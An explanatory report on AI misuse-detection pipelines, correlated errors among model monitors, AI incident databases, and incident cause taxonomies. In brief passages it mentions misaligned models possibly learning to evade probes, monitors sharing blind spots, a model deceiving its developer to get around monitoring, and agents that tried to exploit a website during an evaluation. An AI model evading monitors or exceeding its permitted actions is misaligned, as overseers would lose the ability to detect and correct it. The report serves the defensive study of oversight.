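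Cunningham and colleagues ran the pipeline on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the pipeline would have refused 0.05% of queries. Some of those queries may have been harmful, so the 0.05% is not a false positive rate.

The pipeline used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run a single large classifier on everything. An earlier version used a small language model as its first stage. That version escalated only about 10% of traffic, but the first stage accounted for 77% of the compute because it had to process everything.

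Human testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts to defeat the new pipeline, compared with two in 226,000 earlier attempts against the single classifier. The counts of weaknesses are too small to show that the new pipeline is harder to defeat, but they suggest that the large saving did not greatly reduce protection.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tests probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. In its pipeline, the probe passes prompts that score below a lower threshold and flags those that score above a higher one. A language model decides the uncertain cases in between. The table compares the main probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the language models tested.

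| Error | Probe alone | Gemini 2.5 Flash alone |
|---|---|---|
| Flags an ordinary short prompt | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags a harmless short question about security | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses a short attack prompt | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses an attack inside a very long prompt | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses an attack spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses an attack that an AI has disguised as a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |

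Combining the detectors can help because neither is better at everything. One combination had a lower overall error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. In another comparison, the probe sent 8% of prompts to the language model. The overall error is a weighted average that counts false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as much as misses. Kramár and colleagues warn that most of the differences are within the margin of error.

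Both pipelines look for misuse by people. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) points out that neither deals with misaligned models, which might learn during training to evade a probe. The published error rates therefore don't apply to OpenAI's probes, which look for misbehaviour by the model itself.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Different language models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% by chance, and 42% of the time on another, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from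 different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

In a test on Colombian law, models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

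These results don't apply directly to alarms, because a monitor has only two possible verdicts, so two monitors that are both wrong about a transcript must agree. The important question is how often they are wrong about the same transcript.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas unanimous judges with independent errors would have been right 99.99% of the time.

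A standard formula converts this overlap into an effective number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. More judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Some of the items were ambiguous, so a few of the shared "errors" may have been reasonable readings. But shared difficulty, measured by disagreement among the people, explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

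Newer models also share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been.

If two models each have an error rate of 8% and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the second model would be wrong in about 60% of the cases the first got wrong. If false alarms overlapped to the same extent, it would be realistic to assume that a second stage keeps half of the first stage's false alarms.

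### When one model reviews another's alarms

Adding a detector that uses another company's model may not reduce shared errors much. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The average was only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones.

But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. If a system reported an incident only when both stages flagged it, a second stage that weak could discard many real incidents. A majority vote of six leading models and five small ones was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a set of safety questions, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed group did better, with 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

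Combining detectors that use different kinds of evidence seems more promising. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and a text classifier were less correlated than those of two text classifiers, even though all three were trained on similar data. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. They chose the weights for combining the scores using the test data, which may exaggerate the benefit a little, though equal weights worked nearly as well.

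A reviewer may also be too lenient towards models that resemble it. Kim and colleagues found that models used as graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. The graded answers were to exam questions, so it is unclear how far the same problem affects reviews of an agent's actions. If it does, a reviewer might accept the same bad justification that led the agent to act.

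Shared misses also weaken the random 5% sample that OpenAI sends to review without filtering by its probes. If the reviewer has the same blind spots as the probes, it will miss the same incidents in the sample, making the probes look better than they are.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of cases with trusted labels to measure which errors the judges share, and only then choosing how to combine their votes. For a monitor, those cases would have to include the first stage's false alarms and some known incidents, including ones the first stage missed.

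## What AI incident databases count and what they miss

Most of the base rates used so far are invented, because real ones are hard to find. Public databases of AI incidents hold thousands of cases, but only cases that somebody described in public, and nobody knows what share of all incidents that is. Their definition of "incident" is also broad, so a phone scam with a cloned voice counts just as much as an AI agent that breaks into a computer.

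### From news report to database entry

The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, distinguishes reports from incidents. A report is a source document, such as a newspaper article or a court filing. An incident is the event a report describes, and an editor gives it a number, a date and a short neutral summary. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), the database had more than 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports by 2024, or about four reports per incident.

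Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. If the database already includes the event, the report is added to the existing entry. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets five conditions for a new entry: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal link between the two, some harm or near harm, and at least one source that supports the essential facts. To judge causation, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without AI. They record what the sources allege and don't investigate it themselves. A danger that has not yet led to an event, such as a theoretical attack described in a research paper, goes into a separate category, *issues*.

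The database tends to leave out incidents that monitors catch early, so it is a poor guide to the monitors' recall. It counts a near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, because a built-in safeguard worked. By the same logic, an incident might not count if a developer's own monitor stopped an AI agent in time. Errors that occur only in testing are normally out of scope too.

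A test can still count as an incident if it affects outsiders. In November 2026 the AI Incident Database added an entry about agents that tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, while another company was evaluating the agents.

### The OECD's monitor and AIAAIC

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that collects its entries automatically, as described in OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an event. About 1,000 of these events a day concern AI. A small language model discards the ones that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then label each article in the same way, and the event takes the most common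 label. Finally, another model compares each new entry with the ten most similar existing ones and decides whether any of them belong together.

This is a two-stage detector, and a low base rate affects it as it would any other detector. The OECD's description gives two figures for how many events pass each day, about 10 and 30. If the models wrongly passed 0.5% of irrelevant events, a rate chosen only for illustration, about five of the 10 daily entries under the lower figure would be false alarms.

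A third collection, AIAAIC, relies on volunteers and public submissions. A notice from the Nexa Center (2023), an internet research centre in Turin, describes AIAAIC as covering incidents and controversies relating to AI, algorithms and automation. This scope can include controversies that involve no harm and algorithms that are not AI.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
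| Source | Mostly news, from public submissions and editors' own searches | News articles, selected by software | Public submissions, reviewed by volunteers |
| What qualifies | Alleged harm or near harm in which AI played a part | Actual harm (incident) or plausible future harm (hazard) | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation |
| Unit | One event, with all its reports | One cluster of news articles | One incident or controversy |

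In practice, the databases differ widely in what they count. Of the 17 newest entries in OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* in mid-September 2026, eight were hazards, including a speech by China's minister of state security and a warning from the UN's human rights chief. Neither would count as an incident in the AI Incident Database.

Some of the nine OECD incidents probably wouldn't qualify either. In one, researchers showed that AI tools could exploit a flaw in Georgia's voting equipment. The AI Incident Database would normally treat this demonstration as an issue rather than an incident. Another was Iowa's plan for spending money from a settlement with Meta, a later legal development that Atherton and McGregor would attach to the original event.

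*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that such conflicting definitions make comparable research difficult.

### Counts for 2025 and 2026

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the most widely quoted figure, 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. But TechRound reports that the news site Cybernews counted 346 for 2025 from the same database.

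Both figures may have been correct when they were published. Editors keep adding events from earlier years, so an earlier count of the same year will usually be lower. Late additions are the most likely explanation for the gap of 16, but TechRound doesn't say when Cybernews made its count. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) warns that figures for past years may change.

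The AI Index's count of 362 incidents for 2025, published in April 2026, is already out of date. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries that the database gained between May and July, with their dates. Of the first 122, 37 concern events in 2025. Unless editors have since merged or redated some entries, these alone raise the 2025 total to 399, 10% more than the published figure.

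Only four of the same 122 entries concern 2024. The latest year in a series is therefore the most incomplete, and the rise in recorded incidents from 2024 to 2025 may turn out larger than the published 55%.

There is no comparable yearly total for 2026 yet, but the incident numbers show how fast the database is growing. The ranges below come from Atherton's quarterly posts (2025, 2026) and the highest incident number in use in mid-November 2026.

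| When editors added the entries | Incident numbers | New entries | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 | 36 |
| February–April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 | 36 |
| May–July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 | 49 |
| August–mid-November 2026 | 1619–1828 | 210 | 60 |

These figures count the entries the editors produced in each period, not the incidents that happened in it. Of the 122 entries from May to July, only 72 concern events in 2026.

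The OECD's numbers are much higher. Its monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database listed for all of 2025 at the time of Stanford HAI's count. By mid-September 2026, the monitor had recorded about 17,600 incidents and hazards in total.

### Why the counts are not base rates

A base rate needs a denominator, such as the number of transcripts a monitor examined. Aviation can use passenger miles, and according to the AI Incident Database, air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. For AI, nobody publishes a total number of uses across all systems, and it isn't obvious what the unit should be, because a mile in a self-driving car, a chatbot conversation and a day's work by an agent carry very different risks. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure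 of exposure.

Dividing incidents by use can reverse a trend. Recorded incidents rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025. If AI use had doubled over the same period (an illustrative figure), incidents per use would have fallen by 22%.

Two sources provide a partial denominator for incident counts. The OECD says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but other AI news may just have grown faster. In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those affected, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. So AI incidents did not become more widespread among the surveyed organisations, though they may have become more frequent where they occurred. The increase in frequency is less certain because it is based on only 8% of respondents, and the survey doesn't show how much each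 organisation used AI.

Press coverage also affects the numerator. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) quotes Daniel Atherton, the database's lead editor, as saying that journalists cover only some incidents and people submit only some of those to the database. Harm inside a private company, or in a country whose news rarely appears in English, is less likely to be recorded.

An editor's choice of where to search can change the counts considerably. Reports of manipulated election videos led Atherton to search Kosovo's local news and work backwards. As a result, 15 of the 148 entries from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton cautions that such clusters partly reflect what the editors chose to research. According to the AI Incident Database's *About* page, Atherton had contributed 902 new incidents by July 2026, more than half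 the total, so the yearly counts depend heavily on how much time one person spends on the work.

The usual confidence intervals for small counts are unreliable here because the entries aren't independent. A single research project can add 15 at once. A Poisson calculation gives intervals of 204 to 265 for 2024 and 326 to 401 for 2025, which would rule out chance as the reason for the rise if the entries were independent.

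Definitions also change, as the database keeps adding to its rules for accepting or rejecting reports. It later added the category of issues, along with *variants*, which *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* proposed because one AI system can cause many similar incidents. The OECD switched from older machine-learning methods to language models in November 2024 and has been relabelling its earlier entries, so a jump in its counts around that date could come from the new method.

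Even with fixed definitions, a database can split one event into several entries or group thousands of harms into a single entry. The AI Incident Database has one entry for Discord reportedly banning more than 8,000 users wrongfully, and another for a Taiwanese romance scam with more than 20,000 alleged victims. Two delivery robots reportedly crashed into Chicago bus shelters two days apart, and each crash has its own entry. Since October 2026, the guide has explicitly allowed separate entries for a campaign and for a notable event within it.

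The OECD's software can mistakenly record one event as several. It adds articles to an event for four days, after which new coverage is likely to become a separate event. On 12 September 2026, the monitor added two hazard entries that appear to describe the same news, a call by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down AI development.

### What explains the rise since 2022

The number of recorded incidents is the product of three things:

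recorded incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share of incidents recorded

Stanford HAI's yearly totals stayed below 100 until 2022. According to Booth, the count grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, which implies about 104 incidents in 2022 and a rise of about 3.5 times by 2025. If use had doubled and the share of incidents recorded had risen by 75%, the count would have risen 3.5 times (2 × 1.75) with no change in incidents per use. The doubling and the 75% are illustrative, but nobody has measured the real figures well enough to rule them out.

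ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* reports that generative AI reached more than 53% of the population within three years. Because generative AI started with so few users, its use could easily have grown by more than 3.5 times. In that case, incidents per use could have fallen even though more people were harmed.

Recording has probably improved as well. Atherton attributes part of the rise to closer media scrutiny. RockCyber cites an analysis that attributed a dip in new entries in 2022 to limited collection, not to fewer incidents. If that is right, measuring growth from 2022 would exaggerate it.

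The best evidence that some harms actually became more common is that incident categories moved in different directions. The MIT AI Risk Repository finds that systems for generating video, voice and images now account for about half of reported incidents, after a sharp increase since 2022, while Booth reports that misinformation and discrimination cases fell in 2025. Better recording of all incidents would have raised every category. Journalists may have become more interested in deepfakes, but the tools for making them also became much better and easier to get, so a real increase in deepfake fraud seems very likely. The counts can't show whether a typical use of AI has become more dangerous.

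### Estimating unrecorded incidents from two lists

Researchers can estimate the total number of incidents from the overlap between two lists, using a method called *capture-recapture*. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. Incidents that appear on both lists correspond to the marked fish in the second batch.

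Suppose list A has 300 incidents, list B has 200, and 60 appear on both (illustrative numbers). List B therefore found 60 of list A's 300, or 20%. If it is equally good at finding the incidents that list A missed, its 200 entries are 20% of all incidents, and the total is 1,000. In general, for lists of n₁ and n₂ incidents that share m,

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 300 × 200 / 60 = 1,000

The two lists contain 440 different incidents (300 + 200 − 60), so about 560 of the estimated 1,000 are in neither. Because the overlap varies by chance, the 95% range for the total is roughly 800 to 1,200.

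The formula relies on the lists finding incidents independently, which lists compiled from the same newspapers don't do. Suppose that 1,000 incidents happened, but newspapers covered only 400 of them. List A picks up 300 of the 400 and list B picks up 200, each without regard to the other. List B contains half of the covered incidents, so it shares about 150 with list A. The formula gives 300 × 200 / 150 = 400, which is the number that newspapers covered. It misses the other 600 because they had no chance of appearing on either list.

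With a weaker connection, such as a correlation of 0.3 between appearing on one list and appearing on the other, the expected overlap would be about 115 instead of 60, and the estimate would still fall from 1,000 to about 520.

Other problems push the estimate up. If an analyst failed to recognise 20 of the 60 shared incidents because the lists described them differently, the overlap would appear to be 40 and the estimate would rise to 1,500. This could easily happen if a database counts a campaign as one incident and a monitor counts it as several. Incidents that meet only one list's definition would also inflate the estimate, so the analyst should remove them first. An editor who looks for what other sources missed, as Atherton did in Kosovo, also reduces the overlap.

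With three or more lists, statisticians can model some of the dependence between them, but they still have to make an assumption about the incidents missing from every list.

There seems to be no published capture-recapture estimate for AI incidents. The nearest work may be a framework Booth describes, for which Simon Mylius of MIT FutureTech and collaborators, including the AI Incident Database, are adapting disease surveillance methods. The obvious first comparison, between the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, would mostly estimate how many incidents the news covered, because both depend mainly on news. A list from insurers, hospitals or courts would be more informative. The OECD plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities.

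### What mandatory reporting would add

Laws requiring incident reports could produce a list that doesn't depend on journalists. CSET's review found that China, the European Union, Brazil and Canada had enacted or proposed guidelines for mandatory reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that severe incidents are inevitable over time in systems this complex, and that audits before release may not prevent them all. If so, regulators will need a way to learn about incidents after release.

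Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes some systems used in hiring and critical infrastructure. As enacted in 2024, it requires them to report *serious incidents* to national authorities, normally within 15 days. An incident is serious if it leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
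- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

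Neither law seems to have led to published incident figures so far. California's first anonymised summary is due in 2027. The totals may be small because, as Booth notes, only the most serious incidents meet the reporting thresholds. Most of the scams and faulty court filings in the AI Incident Database would not meet them. McGregor, who founded the database, suggests in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that governments start with AI security incidents.

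Even a short official list would help, because the law fixes the definition and regulators know which companies have to report. Regulators could ask those companies how much people use their systems, which would provide the missing denominator. Researchers could also estimate the total number of incidents by comparing the official list with press reports of equally serious ones. That estimate would again be too low if companies are more likely to report incidents that are already in the news.

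Mandatory reports still depend on detection, because a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. Suppose a company has 100 reportable incidents a year and its monitors catch 20% of them. If better monitors raise that to 60%, its reports will triple from 20 to 60 even though its AI systems behave the same. A company with poor monitors could look safer than one with good monitors, unless regulators also know how many incidents each company misses.

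## How AI incidents are classified by cause

Studies disagree about what causes most AI incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which classifies the entries in the AI Incident Database, tags about half of them as intentional. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) attributes 58% of 202 privacy and ethics incidents to the decisions and practices of organisations. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) concludes that most of 499 incidents came from how people used the systems. All three could be right, because the researchers examined different incidents and defined "cause" differently.

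### Three meanings of "cause"

The MIT causal taxonomy asks three questions about each incident, which the AI Incident Database defines as follows:

- *Entity*: was the main cause a human, an AI system or something else?
- *Intent*: was the outcome an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing some goal?
- *Timing*: did the problem occur before or after deployment, the point at which end users start using the product?

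Each question also allows the answer "other" for unclear or mixed cases. The scheme fits almost any incident but doesn't explain why a system failed. For example, an offensive translation and a robot collision could both be classified as caused by AI, unintentional and post-deployment.

*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents the *Goals, Methods and Failures* (GMF) taxonomy for identifying the technical causes of incidents. It is designed for public reports, which seldom reveal what went wrong inside a system. A coder first records the system's goal, such as face recognition, which is nearly always clear from the reports. The coder then looks up earlier incidents with the same goal and uses technical knowledge to infer how the system worked and what probably failed. The coder marks each label "known" or "potential"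 and links it to the passages that support it. In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were "potential".

The most common known failure in the AI Incident Database's GMF codes is *generalization failure* (68 incidents), which means poor performance in situations unlike the training data. The next most common are unsafe exposure or access (47), lack of transparency (42) and distributional bias (39), which often means that the training data represents some groups poorly. GMF does not suit a deepfake scam, because the AI system does what its user wants. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* acknowledges this gap.

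*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* includes causes outside the technology in its classification. Two researchers read reports from 2023 and 2024 in AIAAIC, the volunteer-run collection. They defined 16 categories of cause in five groups, plus a code for reports that gave no cause.

| Group | Example | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational | Using personal data without informed consent | 117 | 58% |
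| Human | Making deepfakes to harass someone | 69 | 34% |
| AI technical | A false match by face recognition software | 25 | 12% |
| Developer | Designing an app that removes clothes from photos | 10 | 5% |
| Governmental | A gap in the law | 8 | 4% |
| No information | | 15 | 7% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an incident can have several causes. The sample consists of privacy and ethics incidents, many of which concern consent or legal compliance, so organisational causes make up a much larger share than they would in a sample of car crashes.

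### One incident in all three schemes

From 2012 to 2020, the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot likely shoplifters. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 619*, the software allegedly misidentified women and Black, Latino and Asian customers disproportionately. Staff could search the people it flagged, tell them to leave or report them to the police.

The database entry gives MIT codes but no GMF codes, so the GMF codes below are illustrative. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* does not name companies, but one of its examples appears to be Rite Aid.

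| Scheme | Codes |
|---|---|
| MIT causal taxonomy | AI; unintentional; post-deployment |
| GMF | Goal: face recognition (known). Method: convolutional neural network (potential). Failures: distributional bias and generalization failure (both potential) |
| *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* | Potential AI bias; lack of fail-safe measures |

The GMF codes suggest better training data and tests on more varied faces. The code for fail-safe measures suggests a check before staff confront anyone. The MIT codes show that this was an accident with a system already in use, but they don't suggest a particular remedy.

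A complaint by the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, supports the organisational explanation. As an article in the AI Incident Database describes the complaint, Rite Aid failed to test the software or track its false positives, yet kept instructing employees to act on its alerts. The company therefore did not know the software's precision and had no good reason to believe any particular alert.

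The MIT codes for this incident also differ between two copies of the entry. One copy has "AI" and "unintentional", while the copy on a test version of the AI Incident Database website has "human" and "intentional". Either pair is defensible, because Rite Aid deliberately installed the system but presumably did not want it to misidentify customers. It is unclear from the definition of intent whether a coder should judge the installation or the misidentification.

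Another case besides Rite Aid is the AI Incident Database's *Incident 657*, which concerns an alleged takeover of a ChatGPT account that exposed private conversations. The database's English page lists both entity and intent as "other", while its Japanese page lists them as "human" and "intentional".

Researchers can also disagree about the technical facts. According to the AI Incident Database, a March 2023 leak of ChatGPT users' chat titles and payment details was reportedly caused by a bug. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* lists what appears to be the same event among leaks caused by AI hallucinations, in which a model makes things up. The paper's category for AI errors is broad enough to include both bugs and hallucinations, but the two need different fixes.

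### The MIT tracker's shares

The MIT figures come from the AI Incident Tracker, in which a language model reads the raw reports and assigns the codes, and people spot-check the results. Mylius (2025) presented the tool as a proof of concept in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. It now covers about 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *How is AI harming us?*.

The tracker classifies about half of all incidents as intentional and only 2% as pre-deployment. A smaller set of codes in the AI Incident Database covers 988 incidents, of which 416 (42%) are intentional and 22 (2%) are pre-deployment. If those codes had stayed the same, about 63% of the tracker's other 600 or so incidents would have to be intentional to bring the total to half. Some codes have evidently changed, so the 63% is only a rough estimate.

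In the MIT AI Risk Repository's incident tracker, the share of incidents classified as intentional increased every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share attributed to humans instead of AI. Fraud and targeted manipulation also grew as a share of incidents. The repository's *Risk Classification Overview*, an older version of the tracker, attributes 35% of all incidents to malicious actors, but 57% of those reported in 2025.

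The share of incidents attributed to *lack of capability or robustness* (an AI system performing unreliably) fell over the same five years, but the number of such failures may still have risen. For example, if they made up 40 of 100 incidents in one year and 60 of 240 in a later year, their share would fall from 40% to 25% even though their number rose by half. Growth in deepfake fraud could produce this pattern on its own. AI systems have also become more capable, so failures per use may well have fallen, but these shares don't measure that.

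The 2% share for pre-deployment incidents depends on what "timing" means. The AI Incident Database defines it as when the problem occurs, while the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes it as the stage from which the harm stems. If biased training data leads to a wrongful arrest, the harm occurs after deployment but stems from a fault introduced before it. The low share suggests that the language model usually codes when the harm occurred. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* places 14% of its incidents in the training stage, nearly all of them because companies reused people's data to train AI.

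### Why reported shares can mislead

The causes of reported incidents may differ from the causes of all incidents, because some kinds of incident are much more likely to reach a database. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) describes six filters. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it. A database then has to pick up the report, and the incident has to fit the database's definition. A fake video of a politician can pass all six within a day, but people in certain postcodes who are penalised by a credit-scoring model may never learn that a model was involved.

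Small differences at each filter compound. Suppose, for illustration, that an accidental incident is 70% as likely as an intentional one to pass each filter. It is then about 12% as likely to pass all six (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12). If half the recorded incidents were intentional, only about one in ten of all incidents would be. The bias could run the other way for some causes, such as deliberate surveillance that an organisation keeps secret.

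Reporting rules can change how common each cause of incidents appears, as crashes of automated vehicles show. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes, and Mengesha and colleagues count 1,021 in 2025 that involved injury or property damage. That is more than twice the roughly 400 incidents of all kinds in the AI Incident Database for that year. If half of those 400 were intentional, adding the crashes would cut the intentional share to about 14%. This isn't a corrected estimate, because other drivers may have caused many of the crashes, and some crashes have more than one report.

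Failures before deployment are especially likely to stay private. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* found that AI developers had disclosed fewer than 5% of the incidents it examined. The AI Incident Database normally leaves out errors that occur only in testing.

Expert opinion can differ sharply from incident counts. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares an expert ranking of security risks in language models with a ranking based on incidents. Prompt injection, in which someone slips instructions into the text a model reads, ranked first among experts but 12th by incidents. Misinformation ranked second by incidents and 13th among experts. The experts may have misjudged the risks, but prompt injection may also be harder for journalists to notice than a false answer.

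### What a usable taxonomy needs

A usable taxonomy needs clear boundaries between its categories. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) sorts AI failures into six classes, and an independent coder found four of 20 incidents ambiguous. Two of the four involved invented legal advice or citations, which could be classified by mechanism, as hallucination, or by consequence, as legal liability. Recording mechanism and consequence separately would avoid that choice.

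The categories also have to cover every incident, including those in which the technology works as intended. The MIT taxonomy does this partly through its "other" answers, but "other" can mean that the cause was neither a human nor an AI, that the report was ambiguous, or that both answers applied.

A separate "unknown" category would help because public reports often don't reveal the cause. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* found no stated cause in 7% of its reports, while only about 1% of the 988 machine-coded incidents have "other" for entity or intent. The language model that coded them may be guessing when it should leave the answer open. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* points out that even developers may never know the cause if the relevant logs are missing.

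A taxonomy should let coders assign several causes to one incident, and different coders should usually assign the same ones. If they don't, a change in the share of incidents attributed to a cause might only reflect a change of coder.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two coders will agree on some incidents by chance, so the percentage on which they agree can be misleading. *Cohen's kappa* adjusts for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

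κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Suppose two coders each label half of the incidents intentional. If they chose at random, they would agree 50% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5). If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which means they achieved 60% of the possible improvement over chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

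Adjusting for chance agreement is especially important when a category is rare. If two coders each label 2% of incidents as pre-deployment, chance alone would produce 96.1% agreement, so actual agreement of 97% gives a kappa of only about 0.23.

On a common scale, kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial". These labels are conventions, and small samples make any value uncertain. In the example with 80% agreement, the 95% interval for kappa would be about 0.44 to 0.76 with 100 incidents, but roughly 0.1 to 1 with 10. When categories have an order, such as severity levels, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises near misses less than larger disagreements. For the two rankings of security risks, the weighted kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement could have been due to chance.

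### How well people and models agree

Coders seem to find it harder to agree on an incident's cause than on the harm it did. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), two people independently coded 150 of 1,331 incidents involving children. Their agreement was acceptable for the type of harm but only moderate for the type of failure.

Agreement can be much higher with narrow categories. In *Evaluation Blindness*, the independent coder and the author chose the same class for all 20 incidents (a kappa of 1), including the four ambiguous ones, so coders can agree on a label even when the boundary is unclear. With so few incidents, they could still disagree on about 14% of similar cases.

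The MIT tracker's pilot study tested how well language models classify incidents. Two experts independently classified 10 incidents, then discussed their differences and agreed on final codes. Before the discussion, their agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act. All eight models matched the final causal codes more often than the experts had matched each other.

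The comparison favours the models, so it doesn't show that they were better than the experts. Suppose the experts agreed on 80% of the codes and each won half of the disagreements about the rest. Each expert would then match the final answers 90% of the time. A model that matched 85% would beat the experts' 80% agreement rate but do worse than either expert.

The models did worse on the EU risk levels, where four of the eight agreed with the final answers less than expected by chance. With revised instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' agreement on every taxonomy. But the researchers had refined the instructions using the same 10 incidents, so the result may not carry over to new ones. They plan to hold back some human-coded incidents for later checks.

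*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) has a similar limitation. The paper examines which work tasks each incident involved. Two people labeled the incidents with a kappa of 0.89, and a model reached 0.76 against their agreed answers. Better instructions raised the model's kappa to 0.97, but this was measured on the same 100 incidents.

Mengesha and colleagues compared a model's answers with those of individual people, which is fairer than comparing them with an agreed answer. Each question asked whether an incident fit a specific description. Average kappa was 0.56 between people and 0.69 between the model and people for a question about whether an automated vehicle had caused injury or damage. The corresponding values were 0.68 and 0.81 for a question about chatbots and self-harm. The model's answers therefore matched people's answers about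 as consistently as people's answers matched one another, but the test involved only three or four people per question and did not ask about causes.

A model can also classify the same incident differently from one run to the next. When the MIT researchers ran each model three times on the same incidents, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time on average, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only 69%. This variation might explain some of the conflicting codes in the AI Incident Database.

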